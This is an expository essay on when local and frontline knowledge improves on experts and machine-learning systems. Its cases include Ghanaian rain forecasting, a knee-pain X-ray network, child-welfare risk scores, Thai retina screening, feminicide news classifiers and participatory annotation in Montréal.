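Weather forecasting allows a much better test than these stories, which each involve only a handful of claims, because the same people can make hundreds of forecasts that can be checked against a rain gauge. Farmers in Ghana predict rain from clouds, wind, heat and the behaviour of plants and animals. In *Techniques and skills of indigenous weather and seasonal climate forecast in Northern Ghana* (2021), Emmanuel Nyadzi and colleagues scored farmers' forecasts alongside those of the Ghana Meteorological Agency. On average, the farmers and the agency each correctly forecast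 about 30% of daily rainfall events.

Farmers did as well as the national agency, though neither did very well. The figure also leaves out false alarms. A full score has to count them, because forecasting rain every day would catch every wet day but be useless to a farmer. Forecasters usually measure skill as the improvement over a simple rule, such as always giving the usual chance of rain for the time of year.

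Talardia Gbangou and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Ghana's coast in 2019 (*Harnessing Local Forecasting Knowledge on Weather and Climate in Ghana*, 2021). They trained farmers to record the signs they saw and to measure rainfall. On average, a set of signs predicted the next day's rain better than single signs, and it might also beat the agency's forecast for the district.

Results like these are a reason to consider combining the two sources. If farmers and the agency each correctly forecast a third of wet days and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them will be right on about 56% of wet days. If both are responding to the same clouds, they will mostly forecast the same days, and the combined figure will be barely more than a third. In either case, anyone who expects rain whenever one of them forecasts it will also get the false alarms of both. Nyadzi and colleagues later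 merged the two into a single forecast that was, on average, more reliable than either.

The natural signs that farmers use to time planting can become unreliable when the climate changes. For example, a tree may flower in response to warmth, and for generations the rains may have followed a few weeks later. If warming makes the tree flower earlier but the rains don't shift with it, a farmer who relies on the flowering will plant too early.

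Inuit hunters at Baker Lake, in the Canadian Arctic, reported that they could no longer predict the weather as they used to. Elizabeth Weatherhead, Shari Gearheard and Roger Barry checked this against the local weather station's records in *Changes in weather persistence* (2010). They found that spring temperatures had become less persistent, so one day's weather was a poorer guide to the next day's. The hunters had noticed a real change that a chart of average temperatures wouldn't show.

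Scientific models can fail for the same reason. The caesium model was accurate on clay but failed when scientists applied it to peat. People usually use local knowledge where they learned it, which makes it less likely to be applied in the wrong place but protects it much less when the place itself changes.

### Why the successes are famous

People retell the stories of the Cumbrian farmers and the Iñupiat whalers because the locals were right. They have little reason to retell a case in which villagers object to a survey that turns out to be correct. Suppose local people and experts disagree 100 times, and the local people are right 30 times. If researchers write up half of those 30 cases but only a tenth of the other 70, readers will find 15 local successes and seven failures, and will wrongly conclude that local people are usually right when they disagree with experts.

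The same thing happens within a single case. North Slope Borough lists several other claims whalers made to biologists that surveys later confirmed. For example, whalers said that bowheads pass Barrow in three groups each spring, and that some spend the summer nearby instead of going on to Canada. The list is impressive, but it includes only confirmed claims and omits the ingutuk.

Experts have a similar problem, because an agency that publishes its successful forecasts and drops its failed experiments without reporting them will look better than it is.

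Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing the questions before they know who was right, or at least by reporting every comparison they make. Grant Gilchrist, Mark Mallory and Flemming Merkel came closer to doing this in *Can Local Ecological Knowledge Contribute to Wildlife Management?* (2005). They compared local knowledge about four kinds of northern seabirds and waterfowl with separate scientific studies of the same populations. Local knowledge was useful for three of the four, and they advised caution about basing decisions mainly on it without scientific checks. Four comparisons are too few to give a general success rate, but they are more informative than four well-known cases in which local knowledge proved right.

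### When local people are likely to be right

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about whether to trust experts' intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it depends on whether the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and whether people have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They were writing mainly about professionals such as firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers, but the same conditions explain most of the results in this section.

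A hill farmer sees sheep every day and learns within weeks if they are losing weight, and sheep behave much the same from year to year. Farmers had no such experience of caesium in peat, which they could not see and had never dealt with before. Whalers saw bowheads surface through ice every spring, but could not observe the size of the whole population. An AIDS patient knew at first hand how patients got round the rules, but had only their own case from which to judge whether a drug prolonged life.

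Seasonal forecasting is hard to learn from experience because feedback is slow. A farmer who works for 40 years sees only 40 rainy seasons. A sign with no predictive value that is right half the time by luck has about a 4% chance of being right in at least 26 of them. If he watches 20 such signs, unrelated to each other, at least one will probably do that well. Farmers can do better by pooling their experience with neighbours and earlier generations, but neighbours watching the same sky in the same year add little new evidence. Forecasting tomorrow's rain is easier to learn because the feedback arrives the next day.

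These conditions help predict which of a person's claims will be accurate, whether that person is a local or a scientist. An ecologist who has spent two summers in a valley may know less than a shepherd about where the sheep go but more about what is in the grass.

### What a fair test would need

An unbiased test would start with a list of disagreements drawn up before anyone knew the answers, which might include every question on which a region's fishers and fisheries scientists differ this year. Both sides would write down what they expect and how sure they are, and researchers would publish every result, including the uninteresting ones. They would also have to ask people with the relevant experience, because not everyone in a whaling village knows what its whalers know. If some of the knowledge is restricted, its holders would need to agree in advance on what the researchers may record,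 and any claims they held back would limit how far the results apply.

The test would need to compare the forecasts with a simple rule, for the reason the Ghanaian figures show. It should also run long enough to include some unusual years, since people need a sign most in those years and it may work only in normal weather.

The hardest part of testing local knowledge is deciding what counts as the right answer. In 1977 the official estimate was itself in dispute, so it couldn't show whether the whalers were right. Comparing their account with it would have been the obvious test, and they would have failed. The microphones settled the matter because they could detect whales that observers on the ice couldn't see, and because they could have proved either side wrong. If they had detected no whales under the ice, that would have counted against Brower's account.

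## What lived and frontline knowledge has added to machine-learning systems

Builders can sometimes measure what first-hand knowledge adds to a machine-learning system by training the system on that knowledge and comparing its results with the experts' own measure on the same cases. The computer scientist Emma Pierson and colleagues did this for knee pain in 2021.

### Patients' pain as the label

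Doctors usually judge knee damage from osteoarthritis by grading an X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957 and came from research on white British people. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since many people with a low grade have severe pain and some with the highest grade have almost none. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade, and researchers had mostly attributed this to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues wondered whether the grade was missing causes of pain inside the knee. The answer affects treatment, because knee surgery can't treat causes outside it.

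The researchers used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a government-funded study of Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had their knees X-rayed and answered questions about how much each knee hurt, for instance when they straightened it fully. Their answers gave a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means no pain. The dataset had 36,369 observations of 4,172 people, each covering one knee at one visit. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray, using the patient's own report as the ground truth. Radiologists' labels still helped. During training the network also had to predict the standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, which steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

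The team held back 1,295 of the people, with 11,320 observations, for the final test. They split the data by person rather than by image because a knee looks much the same from one year to the next, and the network might otherwise have recognised a knee from training and repeated that person's earlier score.

Among the people set aside, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than everyone else's. The team estimated that 9.7 points of this gap remained between patients with the same standard knee grade, so the grade accounted for about 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3–16%). Between patients with the same network score, an estimated 6.1 points remained, so the score accounted for 43% (33–56%). The network's score also accounted for about twice as much of the pain gap between richer and poorer patients as the grade did.

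The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which suggests that it was not simply inferring patients' race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose network score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

The team also tested whether it mattered whose pain the network learned from. They retrained it on a set with no Black patients, and then on five diverse sets of the same size. Without Black patients, the network reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. With the diverse sets, it averaged 4.9 times as much. Including Black patients therefore roughly doubled the reduction, but the network did better than the grade even without them, probably in part because it was trained to predict the patient's pain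 instead of the radiologist's opinion.

The network predicts individual patients' pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. It could still explain 43% of the racial gap because that gap is a small part of the variation. About 16% of the patients were Black and the standard deviation of the scores was 16.2 points, so a 10.6-point gap makes up only about 6% of the variance (0.16 × 0.84 × 10.6² ÷ 16.2²). Most of the variation is between people of the same race, and the network does not explain most of that variation.

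The study also has no data on whether using the score would help anyone. The team simulated a rule that considers people for knee replacement if they have both severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage with the network instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11% to 22%. But the team couldn't observe how surgeons choose patients or how the additional patients would fare after surgery. The team also doesn't know which features of the knee the network uses. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the team offers no causal explanation for its view that the extra pain comes from inside the knee.

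In this study, patients' lived experience of knee pain supplied the label, and a held-out test showed that the label was useful. Both were needed, because patients know how much their knees hurt but can't feel whether the cause would show up on an X-ray. Radiologists had graded knee X-rays for decades without finding what the network found. The patients only filled in a questionnaire and had no part in designing the system, so the study is good evidence for using what patients know, but it didn't test participation.

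### Later work on knee pain

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained their own networks on more than 50,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which explained 14% of the variation in pain, close to the earlier 16%. In their test set, 710 knees had a grade of 0 but a pain score bad enough to count as a symptom. The network picked out 56% of them, but at a similar cut-off it also flagged 39% of the knees that hurt less than that. It did much worse with the opposite mismatch, finding only 13 of the 88 knees that had the worst grade but little pain.

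Both teams drew on the same group of volunteers, so their agreement can't show that the result would hold elsewhere. Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health have since shown why this matters. They trained networks on the same X-rays to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, though a knee X-ray can't show either habit. Given one patient who avoided beer and one who didn't, the network ranked them correctly 73% of the time. The figure for refried beans was 63%, and guessing would get 50%. The networks had found shortcuts, which are patterns in the images that happen to go along with the answer.

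Pierson and colleagues checked whether their network was using patients' weight or recruitment site as a shortcut, and found no sign that it was. But researchers can only check for the shortcuts they think of. A test on patients from unrelated hospitals would be stronger evidence, and Pierson and colleagues asked for one themselves.

There is also good evidence for causes outside the knee. Mickle, Domenico and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain-related experiences among adults*, studied 468 Black and white adults with knee pain. Factors such as income, neighbourhood deprivation, stress and experience of discrimination together explained 22.3% of the variation in pain intensity. After the team also allowed for factors such as age, weight and pain elsewhere in the body, whether a person was Black or white explained a further 5%. This fits with the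 X-ray results, which left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. The two kinds of cause also overlap, since a badly paid warehouse job can both cause stress and wear out a person's knees.

Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 patients of a large American health system into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had pain of about 8 out of 10 and moderate damage on X-rays, and 54% of its members were Black. Another had more damage but pain of only about 4 out of 10, and 29% of its members were Black. Patients in the group with worse pain were less likely to have a knee replaced, even after the team adjusted for X-ray grade, pain, age, sex and race. A better measure might matter most for these patients, but the study didn't test the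 pain network on them, and hospital records can't show whether an operation would have helped.

Even a good score would affect patients only through a surgeon's decisions. Grote and Keeling therefore argue for judging such systems by the doctor's final decision. They cite an experiment in which people given computer risk scores for criminal defendants judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. If surgeons responded to the pain score in a similar way, the score could reduce the measured gap without changing who gets an operation.

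### Screeners and a faulty risk score

Staff who use a system every day may notice mistakes that its builders can't see. When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It uses official records to predict whether a child will be taken into care or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is very high, the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

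After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been giving the program wrong information about some families, often zeros where there should have been a record. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study how screeners respond to false scores, which no one could ethically have shown them as an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what each score should have been and studied what screeners had done, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

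Screeners did not follow the program blindly, since they treated calls with the same displayed score differently. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose displayed score was lower than the correct one, but to only around 30% of the others. When the correct score was high enough to need a supervisor's approval, they investigated about as often even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

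The comparison so far assumes that the program's corrected score was right. The investigators' findings provide a partly separate check. Among the calls they followed up that had displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others.

Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly spotted them only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the calls the program marked as needing approval to dismiss, and still investigated 57% of those it marked by mistake. They weren't simply ignoring the program, since the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after its launch.

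De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners caught errors largely because they had heard the call and could still open the county's records, which contained the correct information. The screeners had also learned the job before the program existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. A county could easily lose this protection. If this one had shown screeners the score instead of the records to save time, the same people might have missed many of the mistakes.

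### The racial gap in investigations

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that Allegheny's screeners also reduced the disparity between Black and white families that the program would have produced on its own. After the county told them about errors in their data, they published corrected figures in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. In these figures, the program alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the program selected 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

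This comparison makes the screeners look somewhat better than it should. "The program alone" means investigating every child it rated as high risk. That is 58% of all the children, more than the screeners investigated. Some of the difference between the two racial gaps may come from where the researchers set the cutoff for high risk. Before the program, screeners investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. They therefore seem to have kept the program from widening the gap but to have reduced the existing gap very little. The gap in investigation rates also doesn't show which families should have had a visit.

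The correction reversed the results on accuracy. In the first analysis, the program alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children, and screeners using it did so for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4% for the program and 50.4% for the screeners. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it measures screeners against the outcomes the program predicts, and screeners don't agree that those are the right outcomes to use.

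### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny results do not show whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial that could show this, reported in *Better Together?*. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a random draw determined whether they could see a family's risk score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It summarised family history that workers could already look up, but took no account of the new allegation.

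The trial followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as those for injuries and drug exposure, into an index of harm. Children whose families had a visible score did 0.05 standard deviations better on the index (p = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though chance could more easily explain that result (p = 0.068). The index result is fairly close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not this way of combining them.

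The teams got this result by judging better which children they could safely leave alone, not by obeying the score. Among the children they decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen a score later suffered less harm. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the program, and seeing the scores did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children.

The teams' notes may help explain why. When teams had a score, they were 4.3 percentage points more likely to write words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", which suggests they were thinking about what had changed in the family. They also wrote more about siblings and custody. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the program took over the tedious work of adding up a family's history, so workers could concentrate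 on the new allegation, which only they could see.

In this county, the program may also have reduced a racial disparity in the workers' decisions. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the two rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so this estimate is very uncertain.

The trial compared workers who had the program with workers who didn't, so it doesn't directly measure what the workers' knowledge added. Testing the program without workers would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the program would also do better than the program alone, but that estimate relies on modelling what the program would have chosen. Still, the teams improved children's outcomes without following the scores, which would be hard to explain if they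 had no useful information that the program lacked.

### Nurses in Thai eye clinics

Frontline staff sometimes know more about the place where a system will be used than about the decision it makes. In 2018 Google began testing a program in Thailand that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Nurses in local clinics had been taking these photographs and sending them to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. The program could return a result within minutes, and in earlier tests it had been about as accurate as specialists.

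Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed the program and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics, and published the results in 2020. In the first six months the clinics ran 1,838 photographs through it, and it rejected 21% as too poor to read. Its makers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid mistakes. But few of the clinics had a room that nurses could darken properly, and many patients were waiting. Nurses were frustrated when the program rejected pictures they thought they could read themselves. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

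Under the rules, a patient with an unreadable photograph was supposed to see a specialist, who might be far away. Nurses knew how hard the journey and a lost day's work would be for their patients, and some discouraged people from taking part. Testing accuracy on good photographs could not have revealed this problem. The researchers responded by having an eye specialist review the rejected photographs before anyone had to travel.

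Beede and colleagues didn't test whether the nurses could read the rejected photographs correctly, so the study shows that the nurses understood their clinics and patients, but not that they could diagnose disease well. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published results from 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme. The software found 91% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, while the retina specialists who checked the photographs found 85%. A nurse who concluded from the rejected photographs that the software was bad at finding disease would have been wrong.

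### When overrides make decisions worse

In many other settings, people who overrule a program lower its accuracy. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

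Suppose a program is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and staff overturn half of its mistakes and a tenth of its correct answers. They fix 100 cases and spoil 80, which leaves 820 correct, 20 more than the program alone. Now suppose a new version is right in 950 cases and the staff behave exactly as before. They fix 25 cases and spoil 95, which leaves 880 correct, 70 fewer than the program alone. The staff are no worse at their job, but the program makes fewer mistakes for them to catch. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed used AI that is now several years old, so overriding is probably even less useful today where staff have no extra information.

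Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When the judges overruled an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe how the racial gap in jailing grew in Kentucky after judges began to receive risk scores, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

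Helpful overrides usually depend on information the program lacks. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call and could see the correct records. A doctor who reads the same written case as a chatbot has no such advantage. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed cases about equally well with and without GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone did clearly better than either group. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw AI predictions that were more accurate than most of the radiologists' own. Seeing the predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, but seeing the patient's clinical history did.

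Extra information helps only if it bears on the outcome. A judge sees a defendant's face and manner, which aren't in the algorithm's data, but this information could easily make the judge's prediction worse. Staff also need feedback on their overrides, but a screener who dismisses a call may never hear about the family again.

People can also err by trusting a program too much. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on pilots who relied on automatic warnings and stopped looking for problems themselves. Telling staff to override less would make this worse, and telling them to override more would lead them to overturn more correct answers. An agency could instead ask staff to record what they know that the program left out whenever they overrule it. If several screeners write that a family's record is missing from the score, the agency has found a fault it can fix for everyone.

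The agency could also check whether screeners' overrides were right, as long as it doesn't rely only on its own files. If a screener wrongly dismisses a call, the agency may never learn of the abuse, and the mistake will look like a good decision. In Colorado, hospital records solved much of this problem because they covered children whether or not anyone had investigated.

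## Who decides what a system measures

Allegheny County's screeners don't agree that their program predicts the right outcomes, and making it more accurate wouldn't settle that disagreement. Accuracy measures how well a system's output matches a target that somebody chose, so a system can score well even if that target is the wrong one.

Suppose a company wants a program that finds harmful posts on a social network. Five annotators (people who label data) read each of 1,000 test posts, and the company treats the majority's answer as correct. The majority sees harm in 50 posts. In 20 others, four annotators see nothing wrong, but the fifth, who belongs to the group the posts are about, recognises an insult. The company labels these 20 posts "harmless". A model that matches the majority on every post scores 100%, but if the fifth annotator is right, it is 98% accurate and finds only 50 of the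 70 harmful posts.

Hiring more annotators from the same population wouldn't help. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the population, and all its members, but nobody else, would recognise the insult. A random panel of five has less than a 1% chance of having a majority from the group, and a larger panel has an even smaller chance.

Annotators who don't know a community can also see harm where there is none. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. When the researchers told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, fewer of them called it offensive.

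The fifth annotator could still be wrong about the 20 posts, but the company can't find out from its test, because it dropped her answers when it took the majority. On the priority view, her answers should count for more than the others' on these posts. A supporter of common standards could agree if the annotator can explain the insult to people who missed it. On the self-determination view, her community should write the definition of harm.

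### A news classifier for activists

Feminicide is the killing of women and girls for reasons related to their gender. Many governments count these killings badly or not at all, so activists build their own databases, mostly from news reports. In Reimagining the Internet's *Do You Want to Use Data to Fight for Justice?*, Catherine D'Ignazio describes how María Salguero keeps the largest public database of feminicides in Mexico. Salguero spends two to four hours a day scanning the news and records more than 100 details about each case.

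D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten activist groups that record killings of women and found that many deliberately use broader definitions than their countries' laws, which often cover only killings by partners. An official count based on such a law could be accurate and still leave out a sex worker whose client murdered her. Activists also revise what they record and publish. Dawn Wilcox, a school nurse in Texas who runs the database Women Count USA, stopped recording how many children each victim had because she thought the women mattered whether or not they were mothers. A Bolivian group, Cuántas Más, took its map of killings offline because the map might stigmatise some regions.

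Data Against Feminicide, which D'Ignazio runs with other researchers and activists, started designing software with such groups in 2020. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how activists helped build the datasets, evaluate the models and question who the word "feminicide" includes.

The main tool is an email alert, described in *News as Data for Activists* by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues. Each group chooses search terms and a region, and the system collects matching news stories every day. A classifier estimates the probability that each story is about a feminicide, and by default the system discards stories below 0.75. It then groups stories about the same killing, so that activists don't have to read about it repeatedly, and emails the results. About 400 hand-labelled articles were enough to train the first English model,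 and the Spanish one used about the same number.

Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, reports that the pilot classifier correctly classified 81% of 74 held-out articles and identified 93% of those about feminicide. Seven groups then used the tools for eight weeks in 2021. Groups that tracked every feminicide in an area found several cases a week, including some they would otherwise have missed. But three groups in the United States that tracked only killings of Black or Indigenous women sometimes received no useful articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts wasted their time.

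Every week the groups rated whether the tools had made their work easier, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The four groups that tracked all feminicides averaged 3.86. The other three all averaged below the neutral score of 3: 2.83 for the group tracking killings of Black women, 2.75 for the group tracking Black women killed in incidents involving police, and 2.55 for the group tracking missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. These averages are rough because there were only seven groups.

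The held-out test didn't reveal this, because it scored the model on finding any feminicide. Suppose the system sends out 100 articles and 90 of them are about feminicides. Women Count USA can use all 90. A group that records only Black women killed by police might be able to use two, even though the classifier has made the same number of mistakes. Activists had helped choose the label, but it suited only some of them.

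The target was probably not the only problem, and a better label can't help with stories that no newspaper ran. Dogan lists several possible causes without settling on one. The training articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, the search terms may have been too general, and journalists may write about these victims differently or not at all. Bhargava and colleagues add that news stories often leave out a victim's race and misgender trans women. Some Black and Indigenous news outlets publish only on Facebook or as PDFs, which the system can't collect.

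The team responded by building separate models. To find police killings of women, for example, one model picks out stories about police violence, and a second, trained only on such stories, distinguishes feminicides from the rest. In early evaluations, the specialised models returned a much higher fraction of relevant results, though Bhargava and colleagues give no figure. Dogan concludes that participation can't fully prevent failures of this kind. But it helped the team find this one within eight weeks, because the people using the alerts knew which cases they were looking for.

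### Why the activists refused full automation

The researchers once considered a system that would find cases, verify them and enter them in the database by itself, but the activists didn't want it. D'Ignazio says in MIT News' *On Data Science and a Quest for Justice* that they saw witnessing these deaths, along with the emotional burden it brings, as an important part of the work.

The activists did want to lighten their burden. An Argentine group, Mujeres de Negro Rosario, praised the alerts for saving time and reducing emotional strain. *Data activism against feminicide* (Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio, 2023) describes the aim as to "reduce, not replace" the activists' labour. The activists were happy for software to search the news but wanted to read about each woman themselves before adding her to the record.

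D'Ignazio also argues for keeping a person in charge because laws and activist groups define feminicide differently. This reason gets weaker as software improves, since the project already trains different models for different groups, and a current language model can apply whatever definition a group writes down. The activists' own reason doesn't depend on how well the software works, because even a program that filled in the database perfectly would take away the part of the work they most wanted to do. The researchers' proposal treated a complete and accurate database as the goal, but for the activists the database was also a memorial. Cuántas Més, for example, included one victim's favourite mariachi song on her page because she had played in a mariachi band.

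The activists' choice to limit automation has drawbacks. People who read about murders every day burn out, and a slower count may leave some women unrecorded. A legislator who wants complete figures, or a woman who wants her murdered sister counted, might prefer more automation. It is reasonable for the activists to make this choice because the databases belong to them, but a national statistics office would need to weigh it differently.

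They have less control over the software. The researchers own the servers, and the system delivered nothing for more than three months after a news archive it relies on broke down in late 2021. Yuce (2026), reviewing D'Ignazio's book about the project, asks how such tools can outlast academic funding.

### Workshops on what to label

The project next took on a harder task, labelling whether a news story covers a killing responsibly. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues describe the workshops and online labelling they ran between December 2024 and October 2025 with 79 people from 35 countries. Most were activists, journalists or researchers. The team drafted a list of good practices, such as connecting a killing to a wider pattern of violence, and bad ones, such as blaming the victim. Participants tried the list on real articles and suggested changes.

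At the first workshop, 50 people worked in Spanish, English and Portuguese, and translation caused problems. The English list included "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this was translated as *crimen pasional*, a phrase that people have long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants also disagreed about whether a story should say exactly where a killing took place, because countries document crimes differently.

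Published guidelines for journalists conflict over naming victims. Some news organisations name them to honour their memory. South Korean media usually don't, to protect families' privacy. Among Apache and many Aboriginal Australian peoples, naming the dead is deeply disrespectful. A model trained to score stories higher for naming the victim would give a lower score to a reporter who respects that rule.

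The team held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people, and English, with 14. It did not take a vote because 60% of the people at the first workshop spoke Spanish, so one language group could have set the rules for everyone. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and they were able to agree on a working list. They also added detail that outsiders would probably have missed, such as how mentioning machete blows can stigmatise people in Caribbean countries by marking them as poor. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They found it much harder to turn their discussions into shared rules. A participant from Egypt pointed out that English-language coverage in the region is usually more progressive than Arabic coverage, so anyone who looks only at English misses how Arabic-language media discuss these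 killings.

Gao and colleagues say the Spanish speakers reached a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that participants negotiate so that developers can build something for a particular context. Participants don't have to agree on what good journalism is everywhere.

The participants' knowledge improved the labels. One group found six problems in a sample article that the organisers had missed. Professional knowledge helped too, since journalists could tell the others when a suspicious-looking phrase was standard newsroom practice. But the agreement covers only the people who made it, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made it easier to reach. A defence lawyer might object that "he killed his wife", which the list gives as an example of good practice, is unfair to a man who hasn't yet stood trial. The team hasn't yet shown that a model trained on these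 labels works better than one trained on ordinary ones.

Some of these disputes would shrink if annotators recorded facts separately from judgements. Annotators anywhere can record whether a story gives the address of a killing, and each country's group can then apply its own rule about whether stories should include the address. This wouldn't work for victim-blaming, because recognising it takes judgement.

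### From 634 concepts to six criteria

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) looks back at three projects Mushkani worked on in Montréal. One of them, from 2025, aimed to make an image generator produce images of public spaces that residents would find welcoming. Thirty community organisations took part over two years. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. People then made 37,710 pairwise comparisons among 13,462 images on these criteria.

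The team used the comparisons to retrain the generator, making it more likely to produce images like the winners and less likely to produce ones like the losers. In a test on held-out examples, people preferred the new version's images more often than the original's, though they also often gave a neutral answer.

On average, each criterion represented about 106 of the original concepts. Participants helped with that step, but the training method then simplified their judgements again by using the majority's choice in each comparison. A neutral answer might mean that two squares are equally good, that one has better seating and the other better lighting, or that a picture can't show what the person wanted to know. The method can't use any of this information because it requires a winner and a loser.

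Majority choices can contradict each other, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one resident prefers a square with benches to one with trees, and trees to a playground. A second prefers trees, then the playground, then benches. A third prefers the playground, then benches, then trees. Two of the three prefer benches to trees, two prefer trees to the playground, and two prefer the playground to benches. Each resident is consistent, but no single ranking of the squares fits all three majorities.

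In another project, *Street Review*, 12 people rated 60 places on 20 streets for how inclusive they felt, and a model trained on these ratings scored about 45,000 street images. Participants had connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, among other things. The model's only input was images, so its scores shifted towards how a street looks. A model can predict the ratings well and still have this fault, because appearance may correlate with belonging on the 20 streets studied but not elsewhere.

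### When annotators agree less than chance

The third Montréal project, also from 2025, tested whether AI models that interpret images describe city scenes as local people do. Twelve people from seven organisations described 100 scenes on 30 dimensions, some visible and others matters of opinion. Seven models then labelled the same scenes on the same dimensions. Their overall scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels. The models did better on visible features and on dimensions where the people agreed more with each other.

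Researchers often measure such agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each say whether ten scenes are inviting, and half of their 20 answers are "yes". Two answers drawn at random from the 20 would differ with probability 10/19, or about 0.53. If the two people disagree about two scenes, the observed disagreement is 0.2 and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53, or about 0.62. If they disagree about eight, alpha is about −0.52.

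In the Montréal benchmark, alpha was negative on some dimensions. This can happen when people use a word in opposite ways, for instance if one person calls busy streets inviting and another calls quiet ones inviting. A value slightly below zero can also occur by chance in a small sample, and this benchmark had only 230 completed forms for 100 scenes, a little over two per scene. In either case, Mushkani is right that the answers on these dimensions aren't a stable ground truth, so a model that matched them perfectly would only be reproducing the answers of the two or three people who happened to describe each scene.

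### Ontological flattening

Mushkani's name for what can go wrong in such projects is "ontological flattening". An ontology here means the assumptions built into a system about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. Developers flatten an idea when all four of these conditions hold:

- The idea is contested, or its meaning depends on context or history.
- The system fixes it as a narrow category, score, stand-in measure or target.
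- Disagreement, doubt or context disappears, or developers treat it as noise.
- The people affected have no real way to contest or change the choice.

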